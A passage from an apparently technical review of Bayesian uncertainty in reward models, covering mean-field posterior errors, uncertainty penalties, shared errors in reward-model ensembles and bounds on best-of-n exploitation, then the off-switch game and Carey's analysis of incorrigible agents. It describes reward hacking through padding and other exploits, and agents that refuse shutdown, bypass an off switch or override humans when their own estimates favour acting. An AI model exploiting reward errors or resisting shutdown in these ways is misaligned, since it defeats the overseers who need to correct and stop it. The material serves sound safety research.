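The mean-field guard accepts padding and is slightly too cautious about ordinary answers. A Laplace approximation with a diagonal H gives the same figures because it inverts the same diagonal entries. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) note in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that David MacKay had already reported deficiencies in factorized Laplace approximations in 1992.

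More ratings of the same kind make the problem worse. With a million of them, the exact standard deviation for padding is still 1.41t, but the mean-field one falls to 0.002t, so the guard uses an estimate with almost no uncertainty about a direction that none of the ratings tested.

Odgers and colleagues also prove that the two errors are linked. The ratios of mean-field to exact variance along the principal directions of the exact posterior average exactly 1. In this example, the ratio is 1.999 in the direction where quality and length rise together and 0.001 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs is never smaller than the exact variance.

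This can also cause a cold posterior effect, even when the prior and likelihood are correct. Cooling the mean-field posterior to T = 0.5 corrects its width for ordinary answers, but correcting it for padding would require T of about 500. A developer who tunes the temperature on ordinary answers will therefore make the guard even more confident about padding.

Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern on several standard regression datasets. They calculated exact and mean-field posteriors for models with 500 basis functions, then looked for the temperature that brought the two posteriors' predictions closest together. By every measure they tried, the best temperature was below 1 for training and familiar test points. It was always higher for unfamiliar points, and often above 1.

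### When many features move together

With more features, the guard can make the opposite mistake and penalize familiar answers too heavily. Suppose that 1,024 features always rise and fall together in the training data, that λ = 0.25, and that the ratings add the same total precision of 500 along the shared direction. For feature lists scaled to length one, the exact posterior gives a familiar combination a standard deviation of 0.045 and an untested one a standard deviation of 2. Mean-field inference gives both 1.16, because it spreads the evidence from one direction evenly over all the weights. The guard then penalizes familiar answers as heavily as unfamiliar ones. Odgers and colleagues prove that in the limit of infinitely many such features, the mean-field variance returns to its prior value.

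The result also depends on how the developer represents the features. Replacing quality and length with their sum and difference, suitably scaled, makes the precision matrix diagonal, so mean-field inference is exact. For a reward model with frozen features, keeping all of H is simpler. With 4,096 features, H has about 17 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle, and the linear reward model in *RewardUQ* uses the full matrix. This failure is therefore easy to avoid in the final layer, but much harder to avoid in a posterior over a whole network.

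### Evidence from networks with hidden layers

The proofs by Odgers and colleagues cover only linear models, but experiments on small networks show both errors. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units, fitted to two separate clusters of data. HMC gave high uncertainty in the gap between the clusters. Mean-field inference and Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off units, gave as little uncertainty in the gap as near the data. All the methods used the same kind of network, so this overconfidence came from the approximations rather than the prior.

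Depth helps to some extent. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a mean-field network with three hidden layers showed considerable uncertainty in a gap in the training data, though less than HMC. Ordinary benchmarks can miss the problem. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that mean-field inference performed well on a standard set of regression tasks but could fail catastrophically when the test points came from such a gap.

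Very wide networks can make the opposite error. Coker and colleagues prove that for some activation functions, including tanh, the best mean-field posterior approaches the prior as the network widens, whatever the data. In one experiment with two observations, −1 and +1, the predicted mean stayed within roughly 0.01 of the prior mean when the network had more than about 1,000 hidden units. The theorem doesn't hold for ReLU networks, but they can also underfit. Odgers and colleagues used IVON to train two networks on a sine wave, and the network with 512-unit layers was much less certain about the region containing the data than the network with 16-unit layers.

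Excess variance on familiar inputs plausibly explains why Bayes by Backprop and IVON benefited so much from cooling on the image benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not compare their approximations with exact posteriors.

### From image benchmarks to reward models

Image benchmarks can still rule methods out. If an approximation classifies digits worse than ordinary training at every temperature, a developer has little reason to expect accurate rewards from it. The benchmarks can also show that a temperature chosen for one method is wrong for another. They are much less informative about how well a method detects unfamiliar answers, because the best settings for classification may not be the best for detecting novelty. When Fortuin and colleagues cooled their sampled posteriors, detection of unfamiliar images got worse in the fully connected and small convolutional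 networks but better in a residual network on CIFAR-10.

Methods can also rank differently on accuracy and on detecting unfamiliar images. In *Humble your Overconfident Networks*, Millard, Zhao and colleagues (2025) refined trained networks with a sampler that keeps a weighted set of particles. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of five ordinary networks was more accurate than the sampler, at 93.7% compared with 91.2%. In separate detection tests, the sampler had a higher AUROC on all four sets of unfamiliar images, including 0.904 compared with 0.888 on CIFAR-100. Millard and colleagues weakened the likelihood by raising it to a power η, equal to one divided by the number of training images, although they call the resulting posterior cold. These results are poor evidence about that posterior itself, because the sampler started from trained networks and could lose performance if it ran for too long.

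Another difference from these classifiers is that most reward models start from a pretrained language model. *RewardUQ* found that this starting point and model size mattered most when it compared ensembles of small networks on frozen features, ensembles of LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout and the Bayesian linear model. It scored them on a standard set of comparisons, rewarding confident correct predictions and penalizing confident errors. No method scored best in every case. The small-network ensembles and the Bayesian linear model, which both rely on frozen features, did much better when the language model had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. With a generic language model, they did worse than the other two methods, which depend less on the quality of the initial features. The benefit of larger models also diminished, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their greater overconfidence.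 Experiments on image networks trained from scratch cannot show any of these effects.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compares five methods on small reward models for simulated control tasks, with 60 comparisons per task. The paper's own method updates a Gaussian posterior over 200 directions in the space of weights. It matched or beat ensembles, dropout and two last-layer methods at predicting preferences, and had the lowest calibration error in the one task where calibration was measured. But it allows no uncertainty outside those 200 directions. If an exploit depends on a change in the weights outside them, the guard can't detect it, just as it can't with the model without a length feature.

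Zhou and Biyik also trained control policies on the average predicted reward, and the policies performed similarly whichever method produced that average. The researchers did not subtract a penalty for uncertainty, and they left the use of their posterior against reward hacking to future work. *RewardUQ* likewise ran its tests on fixed comparisons, not on answers that a search had selected for their high rewards.

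## Theorems on penalizing uncertain rewards and on errors all models share

To guard against reward hacking, a developer has to turn a spread of plausible rewards into a single number. So far, the developer has picked the penalty weight k. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a penalty from the KL-regularized objective that reinforcement learning already uses. The formula takes the spread as given, so it doesn't protect against an error that every plausible model makes. Other theorems describe how such errors remain after averaging and why they can't be detected from the models' scores alone.

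### The pessimistic effective reward

Let p be the distribution of plausible rewards r for one answer, from a posterior or an ensemble. Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who replaces p with a less favorable distribution Q. The adversary wants a low average reward but pays β for each unit of KL divergence between Q and p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

effective reward = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }.

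To solve this, let C = E_p[e^(−r/β)] and Q*(r) = p(r) e^(−r/β) / C, which shifts probability toward low rewards. Writing out the logarithms gives, for every Q,

E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) = β KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C.

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*. The minimum is therefore

effective reward = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

If p is Gaussian, the expectation equals e^(−mean/β + variance/(2β²)), so

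effective reward = mean − variance/(2β).

Three rules that Coste and colleagues (2024) tried on ensembles follow from this result. As β grows, the penalty for changing p rules out any change, and the effective reward approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes, and the effective reward approaches the lowest score that any member gives. The Gaussian case gives their variance penalty, with 1/(2β) in place of a weight that the developer tunes.

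The Gaussian formula can be far off when an ensemble's scores fall into two clusters. Suppose eight of ten members score an answer at 5 and two score it at 0, so the mean and the variance are both 4.

| β | Exact effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −16.00 |

At β = 1 the Gaussian formula penalizes uncertainty too little, and at β = 0.1 it gives a score far below the lowest one in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles. With five members, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%, and the distribution's shape is even harder to estimate.

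The formula also needs p to have a light lower tail. If that tail is heavy, as in a Student-t distribution, the expectation is infinite and the effective reward is minus infinity for every answer. Hahami and colleagues suggest using low quantiles in such cases.

The derivation explains the form of the penalty better than its size. In their formula, β controls both how strongly the adversary is restrained and how strongly the language model is kept near its reference copy. They use the same value for both for simplicity, but acknowledge that the two need not be equal. A developer who sets them separately again has to choose the penalty's weight.

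### Why Bayes' rule alone adds no penalty

The ideal KL-regularized policy multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β). When r is uncertain, one Bayesian approach is to average this multiplier over the plausible rewards, which gives

effective reward = β log E_p[e^(r/β)],

or mean + variance/(2β) in the Gaussian case. Uncertainty now raises the score, because the exponential rewards a possible gain more than it punishes an equal possible loss. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4 points, and β = 1. The multipliers are 1 and 54.6, and their average of 27.8 corresponds to an effective reward of 3.3, well above the mean of 2. The pessimistic formula gives 0.7.

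This bonus depends on treating e^(r/β) as the probability that an answer is optimal. A Bayesian who maximizes expected reward uses the mean, without a bonus or penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about a training algorithm that compares each answer's reward with its group's average. Averaging that difference over a Gaussian posterior on the reward model's final layer gives the ordinary update.

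If the posterior is correct, it is also safe to search for the option with the highest expected reward. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) discusses a paradox that the statistician Philip Dawid described in 1994. A posterior already takes all the data into account, so an option's posterior is the same whether someone chose it in advance or picked it for its high score.

A wrong prior removes this protection. Suppose true quality has a standard Gaussian distribution and the observed score adds independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The best-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average score of 4.58 and an average quality of 2.29. The correct posterior mean is half the score, which matches this answer's quality on average. If the prior instead assumes that quality has a variance of 4, the posterior mean is 0.8 times the score, or 3.67 on average. This overstates the answer's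 quality by 1.38, about 1.5 times the posterior standard deviation under that prior. The same wrong prior causes no average overstatement for randomly chosen answers, so checking only their average error would not detect the problem.

According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), selection needs no correction if the true values and the data vary together, as they do when a company tests many different product changes. It does need correction when the company tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the favorable results. A developer has many answers but only one true reward function, so the Bayesian guarantee holds on average over the reward functions that are plausible under the prior, but not necessarily for the true one.

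Mudd and colleagues protect against a wrong prior by shrinking extreme estimates proportionally less, which preserves the strongest results. This makes sense for product tests, but it is risky for a reward model whose highest scores may be exploits. In the example above, their estimator would rate the winning answer at about 3.9 even with the correct overall scale.

The reasons to penalize uncertainty are therefore aversion to risk or distrust of the posterior. Distrust is an awkward reason, because the size of the penalty comes from the variance of the same posterior that the developer distrusts.

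### A variance four times too small

At β = 0.5, the Gaussian formula subtracts the variance from the mean. An ordinary answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 therefore scores 1.75, while an exploit with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 0.

| | Ordinary answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Calibrated variance | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| Effective reward | 1.75 | 0.00 |
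| Variance four times too small | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Effective reward | 1.94 | 3.00 |

If the reference copy produces the two answers equally often, the ideal policy with the calibrated variance produces the ordinary answer 33 times as often as the exploit. With the smaller variance, it produces the exploit eight times as often as the ordinary answer.

Several mistakes described earlier make the variance too small, including counting every judgment four times and cooling the posterior to T = 1/4. If every variance is too small by the same factor, a larger penalty weight corrects the problem, and Hahami and colleagues suspect that tuned weights may already compensate for such errors. A larger weight is a poor correction for mean-field inference, which can underestimate the variance of exploits while overestimating that of ordinary answers.

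Small ensembles also produce the error by chance. If five members' scores are independent Gaussian draws from a correct posterior, the estimated variance is less than a quarter of the true one for about 9% of answers. A search that subtracts the estimated variance will favor those answers.

### What averaging keeps and disagreement misses

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, ask how well disagreement among J models tracks the error in their average. They write the score that model j gives an answer as

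score_j = quality + offset_j + error_j.

The offset is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cannot change which answer wins. The errors average zero over the candidate answers. Suppose each has variance σ² and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. Averaging the scores combines J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, which gives

variance of the mean error = σ² (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

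Disagreement is the average squared distance of the models' scores from their mean. If the models have equal offsets,

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The two quantities add up to σ², so for a given σ² one can grow only if the other shrinks. The table shows both for five models.

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20σ² | 0.80σ² |
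| 0.5 | 0.60σ² | 0.40σ² |
| 0.75 | 0.80σ² | 0.20σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.92σ² | 0.08σ² |

As the errors become more correlated, the average becomes less accurate while a penalty based on disagreement gets smaller. At ρ = 0.75, disagreement is a quarter of the variance it is supposed to estimate, the same shortfall that made the exploit win above. Adding models does little to reduce the average's error. At ρ = 0.5, going from five models to infinitely many lowers its variance only from 0.6σ² to 0.5σ².

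Disagreement between the models can also be too high. If they have different offsets on a prompt, their scores differ for every answer to it, even when they rank the answers identically.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can measure the error that all the models share. Take any function h of the prompt and answer that averages zero over the candidates. Replace the true quality with quality + h, and every model's error with error_j − h. Then

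(quality + h) + offset_j + (error_j − h) = quality + offset_j + error_j.

Every score is unchanged, and so is every statistic computed from the scores, but the shared error has changed by h.

For instance, let h be a bonus for long answers. If five models all give this bonus, their scores are the same whether or not length makes answers better. Their disagreement is therefore the same too, and so is the penalty.

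A Bayesian could add a term for the shared error to the model and give it a prior. The scores then determine only the sum of quality and shared error, so the prior alone determines how much of a high score the guard counts as quality, as in the quality-and-length example.

The proof doesn't rule out using outside information, and logic can provide some. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, ask two language models to judge contradictory claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in six of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. The test then confirms six of the 10 shared errors. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true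 claim, so its two answers are consistent and can look correct.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets. After they adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the test certified at least 11% as false without using labels. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors, from 0.36 to 0.26 in one set of measurements, but barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim (9.8% compared with 8.9%).

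The test has limited use for reward models. A single score can't rank A above B and also B above A, so comparisons never produce a contradiction. A guard that accepts any answer above a threshold could still fail the test by accepting two answers that contradict each other.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained detectors on the models' internal activations. The detectors ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claims, but only 64% to 66% of the time on new datasets. Optimization tends to produce unfamiliar answers, so the lower figures are more relevant to guarding against reward hacking.

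### How much a search can exploit

Afrin and Shihab then bound how far best-of-n sampling can inflate the average score. They assume that the mean error is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with some variance v. For any t > 0,

E[largest error among n answers] ≤ (1/t) log Σ E[e^(t · error)] ≤ (log n)/t + tv/2.

Choosing t = √(2 log n / v) makes the right-hand side as small as possible and gives

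expected overstatement of the selected answer ≤ √(2v log n),

apart from the average offset. The selected answer had the highest score, so any better answer it displaced must have had a lower error. The expected loss of quality compared with the best candidate is therefore at most twice the same bound.

For Gaussian errors with variance σ² = 1 and n = 12,500 answers, the bound on overstatement is 4.3 points for one model. If the models' errors have correlation ρ = 0.5, the bound is 3.4 points for five models and 3.1 for infinitely many. The bound grows slowly with n, and adding models lowers it only until the error they share dominates.

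The assumption about tails matters more than it appears from these numbers. If one answer in 10,000 were an exploit that every model overrated by 10 points, and the models otherwise made almost no errors, the variance of the mean error would be only 0.01. Setting v to 0.01 would give a bound of 0.43 points for 12,500 answers, although there is a 71% chance that at least one of them is an exploit. The smallest v that meets the assumption is about 5.4, more than 500 times the variance. Afrin and Shihab warn that a covariance estimate does not establish the tail condition. In this example, a sample of a few hundred answers would probably contain no exploit.

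Heavy-tailed errors remove the guarantee altogether. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if large errors are common enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high learned reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference copy, and true quality need not improve at all. The policy puts a small probability c/t on answers with an error above t, which adds at least c to the average reward, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. The paper also proves that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit.

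Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed, including those for 16,000 answers from a chat model. But they doubted that real errors are independent of quality, and thought future reward models could have heavier tails.

The search bound also assumes that the candidates come from a fixed distribution. It extends to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors still average zero and keep the same tails each time the search adapts. Afrin and Shihab note that repeated training can violate this condition by moving the language model toward answers that the ensemble overrates.

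### Two outside measures of quality

Shared error can't be detected from the scores alone, so Afrin and Shihab compare the scores with an anchor, an outside measure of quality such as a check of the final answer to a math problem. A single noisy anchor is not enough, because its mistakes affect every model's apparent error equally and can't be distinguished from shared error. In a simulation, using a single anchor with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626 for the variance of the mean error, which was actually 0.625.

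Two anchors solve this problem if their errors η₁ and η₂ average zero and are uncorrelated with each other and with the models' errors. Multiplying the mean error measured against one anchor by the mean error measured against the other gives, on average,

E[(mean error − η₁)(mean error − η₂)] = variance of the mean error.

The simulated estimate was 0.623. But if both anchors overrate long answers exactly as the models do, the length bonus cancels inside each pair of parentheses and the estimate does not include it. Two more language models trained on similar data are therefore poor anchors.

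The audits of real models show that the remedy is hard to apply. When two reward models from different families served as anchors, their rank correlation was 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, for which no exact check exists. On the math problems, Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the two-anchor estimate into a guaranteed bound on the search. With 80 pairs of answers, the bound was no tighter than the range of the scores in any of 855 settings. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

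In another audit, averaging four reward models helped only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would, which corresponds to a correlation ρ of roughly 0.55. Compared with a single model, the larger panels reduced the overestimation of the selected answer by 33% with one generator and 46% with another, but they reduced the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. The audit measured these errors against one held-out reward model, so some of the apparent correlation may come from that model's noise.

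In the most direct test, five reward models scored 32 candidate answers to each of 120 math problems, and the candidates were checked against exact answers. At least one candidate was correct for 44 problems. Selecting by average score found a correct answer for 12 of them, while subtracting an uncertainty penalty or using the minimum score each found one for 13, so the penalty had no detectable advantage over averaging. The five-model average beat the typical single model by 2.8 percentage points. The test is weak evidence about reward hacking because the generator was small and solved only 3% of the problems per attempt.

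### Ensembles that converge on a shared bias

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study a language model optimized against the average of J reward models, which they treat as independent draws from one training process. They call the average over infinitely many draws r̄. They prove that as J grows, the true reward the language model earns approaches what it would earn if optimized against r̄, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√J. The ensemble leads to the ideal policy if r̄ equals the true reward, but if the training process is biased, it leads to the policy that is ideal for the biased reward.

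The proof has two steps. First, the average of J independent models typically differs from r̄ by an amount proportional to 1/√J. Second, a bound shows that if two rewards are close on the reference copy's answers, they lead to policies with similar true reward. The written proof covers only the unbiased case, but this bound applies to any two bounded rewards, so the same steps work for a biased r̄.

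Suppose 1% of the reference copy's answers contain padding, and the training process leads every reward model to score such answers two points too high. At β = 0.5, the ideal policy for r̄ multiplies their odds by about 55, so padding appears in 36% of answers. A larger ensemble approaches this figure more reliably. Subtracting a disagreement penalty doesn't help, because the models all add the same two points and so don't disagree about them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the theorem to explain the "herding" that Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) observed in ensembles of reward models.

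The rate of convergence is a poor guide to how many models are enough. If rewards lie between −5 and 5 and β = 0.5, the constant in the second bound can be as large as 970 million. The real gap may be far smaller than in this worst case, but the theorem does not guarantee that five or ten models come close to r̄.

### When a posterior behaves like an ensemble

Posterior draws also form an ensemble of this kind. Their average converges to the posterior mean, so the policy converges to the one ideal for that mean, however large the mean's error is. Strictly, the theorem requires bounded rewards, and draws from a Gaussian posterior are unbounded.

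The covariance formulas show when disagreement among the draws is a good measure of that error. Suppose the prior and the likelihood are correct. Given the data, the true reward function is then effectively one more draw from the posterior. Let s² be the posterior variance of an answer's reward. Each draw's error is the difference between two independent samples, so it has variance 2s². The errors of two draws have covariance s², because both are measured from the same true reward. Their correlation is therefore exactly 1/2, and

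variance of the mean error = s² (1 + 1/J),

expected disagreement = s² (1 − 1/J).

With many draws, both approach s², so disagreement is the right size. The example of five models with ρ = 0.5 therefore matches five draws from a correct posterior, and the gap between 0.6σ² and 0.4σ² comes only from the small number of draws.

With many draws and any other correlation ρ, the squared error of the mean is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the disagreement. At ρ = 0.8, the posterior variance is only a quarter of the squared error. When judges' preferences form a cycle, the draws all converge on the same wrong predictions and ρ approaches 1. A posterior that is too wide has ρ below 1/2. The unbiased ensemble in the convergence theorem has ρ = 0 because its members scatter around the true reward, so a penalty based on its disagreement would be too large.

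Separately trained networks are not posterior draws in this sense. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) points out that ordinary ensemble training lacks the noise that a sampler needs. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) instead treats an ensemble as an approximate posterior that puts all its probability on a few fitted networks. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, show that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging under a prior that is learned from the same data and also consists of isolated points. By the argument above, the networks' disagreement has the right size only if the true reward is like one more of these points, which is implausible if every network learned the same bias.

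A wide posterior can do better than an ensemble when the data leave a question open. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a dataset in which judges compare answers that use a search tool only with each other, and answers written from memory only with each other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same number to the reward of every answer in one group doesn't change the fit, so the data don't determine the gap between the groups. Reward models that start from the same pretrained network may still all learn a similar gap, and an ensemble of them would then show little uncertainty about it. A posterior with a separate parameter for the gap keeps its full prior uncertainty about it, so the guard can penalize optimization that moves from one group to the other. The size of that penalty still depends on λ.

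## Formal models of agents uncertain about their objective

Besides subtracting a penalty, an agent can use uncertainty about its reward to decide when to ask a person before acting, or when to accept being switched off. Researchers have studied this idea mainly in formal models, where an ideal agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximizes expected utility. They can use these models to prove what an agent with given beliefs has reason to do, but not that a trained network has such beliefs. The conclusions also depend on the prior, much as the guard's decisions do.

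### The off-switch game

The best-known model is the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action worth u to a human. The human knows u, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which yields u, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human.

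A rational human allows the action exactly when u is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)] to the robot. Without waiting, the best it can expect is max(E[u], 0). The gain from deferring is the difference:

Δ = E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the belief is Gaussian with a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ,

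Δ = σ φ(μ/σ) − μ Φ(−μ/σ),

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Φ the probability of falling below a given value. For a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the gain is 0.352 − 0.154, or about 0.20. For the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1, it is about five billionths.

Both robots would act if they could not ask the human, because their posteriors have the same mean. If asking reduced utility by 0.01, the first robot would still ask, but the second, whose posterior is ten times too narrow, would not. A posterior that is too narrow can therefore remove the reason to defer, even when the human never makes a mistake.

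Too much uncertainty is also a problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that also received a noisy measurement of the human's preferences. Its actions were most valuable when the variance of its belief equaled that of the correct posterior. Increasing the variance further made the robot more willing to defer but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### When the human makes mistakes

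A human who sometimes presses the switch by mistake gives the robot a reason to act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the human allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−u/c)), where a larger c means more random decisions. Mistakes are then most common when little is at stake. For a Gaussian belief they proved that

Δ = σ² E[slope of this probability at u] − |μ| P(the human overrules the robot's best guess).

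The first term measures how much the robot learns from the human's choice, and the second measures how much it would lose if the switch were pressed at random. At c = 0.5 and a mean of 0.5, the robot gains about 0.10 by deferring if its standard deviation is 1, and loses 0.13 if it is 0.1.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumptions about the shape of the belief and of the errors. They represent a fallible human as a rational player who, with some probability, wants the opposite of what is good for them. The value of deferring is then

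Suppose an agent is uncertain about the utility u of an action and lets a human decide whether to allow it. If blocking the action yields zero utility, and the human's decision depends only on whether u is negative, the agent's expected utility from deferring is P(u ≥ 0) · P(allows | u ≥ 0) · E[u | u ≥ 0] + P(u < 0) · P(allows | u < 0) · E[u | u < 0].

(The printed theorem has the probability of a correct decision in the last term, but the proof gives this version.) Subtracting the value of acting at once shows that a robot that would otherwise act should defer if the harm it expects correct vetoes to prevent exceeds the benefit it expects to lose to mistaken ones.

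The table applies this rule to a belief with mean 0.5 and a human who errs equally often whatever the stakes.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Gain from deferring to a perfect human | Highest error rate at which the robot still defers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.000000005 | about one in 94 million |

A robot is sometimes right to override people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the robot decides whether to defer using only its own estimates, so a bad prior can lead it to override people when it shouldn't. Neth (2025) builds an objection on this in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. In one example, an assistant can book a hotel for Alice and believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every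 value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice first has an expected value of 40.5. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking. At an error rate of 2%, a "no" would leave it 84% sure that she dislikes the hotel, but it would still expect the booking to be worth 2.8.

The off-switch game was meant to spare programmers from specifying the correct reward. Neth replies that the correct prior is presumably just as hard to specify. Neth also doubts that real agents will update exactly by Bayes' rule, which is computationally intractable in general. An agent unsure of its own updating, Neth shows, can rationally refuse free information.

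Even an AI with correct beliefs may not always defer to a rational human if each knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows whether its code is written for the old or new version. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while running new code is worth −5 and 5. If the AI always waits for approval, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average rises to 7/4. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information can make the AI defer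 less.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that uncertainty about the objective is still necessary for a robot to leave its off switch enabled when the human is imperfectly rational. The proof assumes that the human and the robot share a known prior, which the paper describes as unlikely in practice.

### Carey's faulty agents

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a human and a machine both maximize the human's reward, which only the human knows. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens when programmers make a mistake in the machine's reward function.

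In Carey's games the unknown part of the reward is a number θ, equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so either 2 or −50, and a safe one is worth 1. The agent has this formula in 90% of games. In the other 10%, a sign error changes it to 2 + 52θ, and the agent doesn't consider that its formula may be wrong.

The faulty agent is still uncertain about θ, but it values the risky action at 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human recommends. In 5% of games, the formula is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50 points. These games contribute −2.5 to the average, so the human's expected score is −1.05 even with perfect instructions.

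An off switch that the agent can choose to ignore does not help, because the faulty agent values shutting down at 0 and continuing at 2 or 54. The agent is certain that u is positive, so Δ is zero, and Δ becomes negative once the agent allows for human error. Carey then tried several repairs.

| Design | Faulty agent, told to shut down | Human's best expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides whether to obey | Continues | Negative |
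| Hard-coded obedience | Shuts down | Positive (at least 0.9) |
| Hard-coded obedience, with a way around the switch | Takes the way around | Negative |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a correct agent | 0 |
| Reward for shutting down equals the value of continuing; the way around costs a little | Shuts down | Positive |
| The same, but the way around pays a little | Takes the way around | Negative |

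The fifth and sixth designs use utility indifference, which compensates the agent for shutting down so that it has no preference between shutting down and continuing to run. This simple version fails if the agent gains even a tiny benefit from disabling the switch, such as reusing its parts.

Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failures. Suppose the agent has the correct formula and believes that the human gives the wrong instruction once in 200 times. An instruction to shut down multiplies the odds that θ is 1 by 199. The agent will continue anyway if the resulting probability that θ is 1 is below 1/26, which happens if the prior probability was below about one in 5,000. A second independent instruction would stop the agent unless the prior was below about one in a million, and no number of instructions would stop it if the prior was exactly zero.

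Checking the model against human behavior does not reliably catch such errors. In one proposal, the agent obeys at first, tests whether its model predicts the human's choices, and defers permanently if the predictions are poor. Carey describes an agent that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It passes the test because it predicts the human's choices perfectly, and then it always performs the bad action. The reward model without a length feature passed tests of fit for a similar reason.

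As a remedy, Carey proposes a shutdown module that overrides everything else and is small and simple enough for programmers to verify. The agent should have no incentive to damage or avoid the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the agent's prior, reward and list of actions are wrong. Carey thinks such a module is feasible but does not build one. The incentives are the hard part, because hard-coded obedience fails once the agent finds a way around it, as the table shows.

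Carey and Everitt later identified three conditions that together guarantee that the human does not lose on average, even if the agent's prior is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates them: the agent must shut down when told to, the human must tell it to whenever shutdown looks better from what they know, and immediate shutdown must be harmless on average. The guarantee therefore depends on a reliable shutdown mechanism and an attentive human rather than on the agent's beliefs.

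### A written reward as evidence

In these games the agent learns from instructions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. The designer writes it with certain environments in mind, so it shows which behavior they want there but gives little information about what they want in other environments.

They assume that the intended reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w. Let f be the average total of each feature when a robot follows the written reward in the training environment. A designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behavior that scores well under w:

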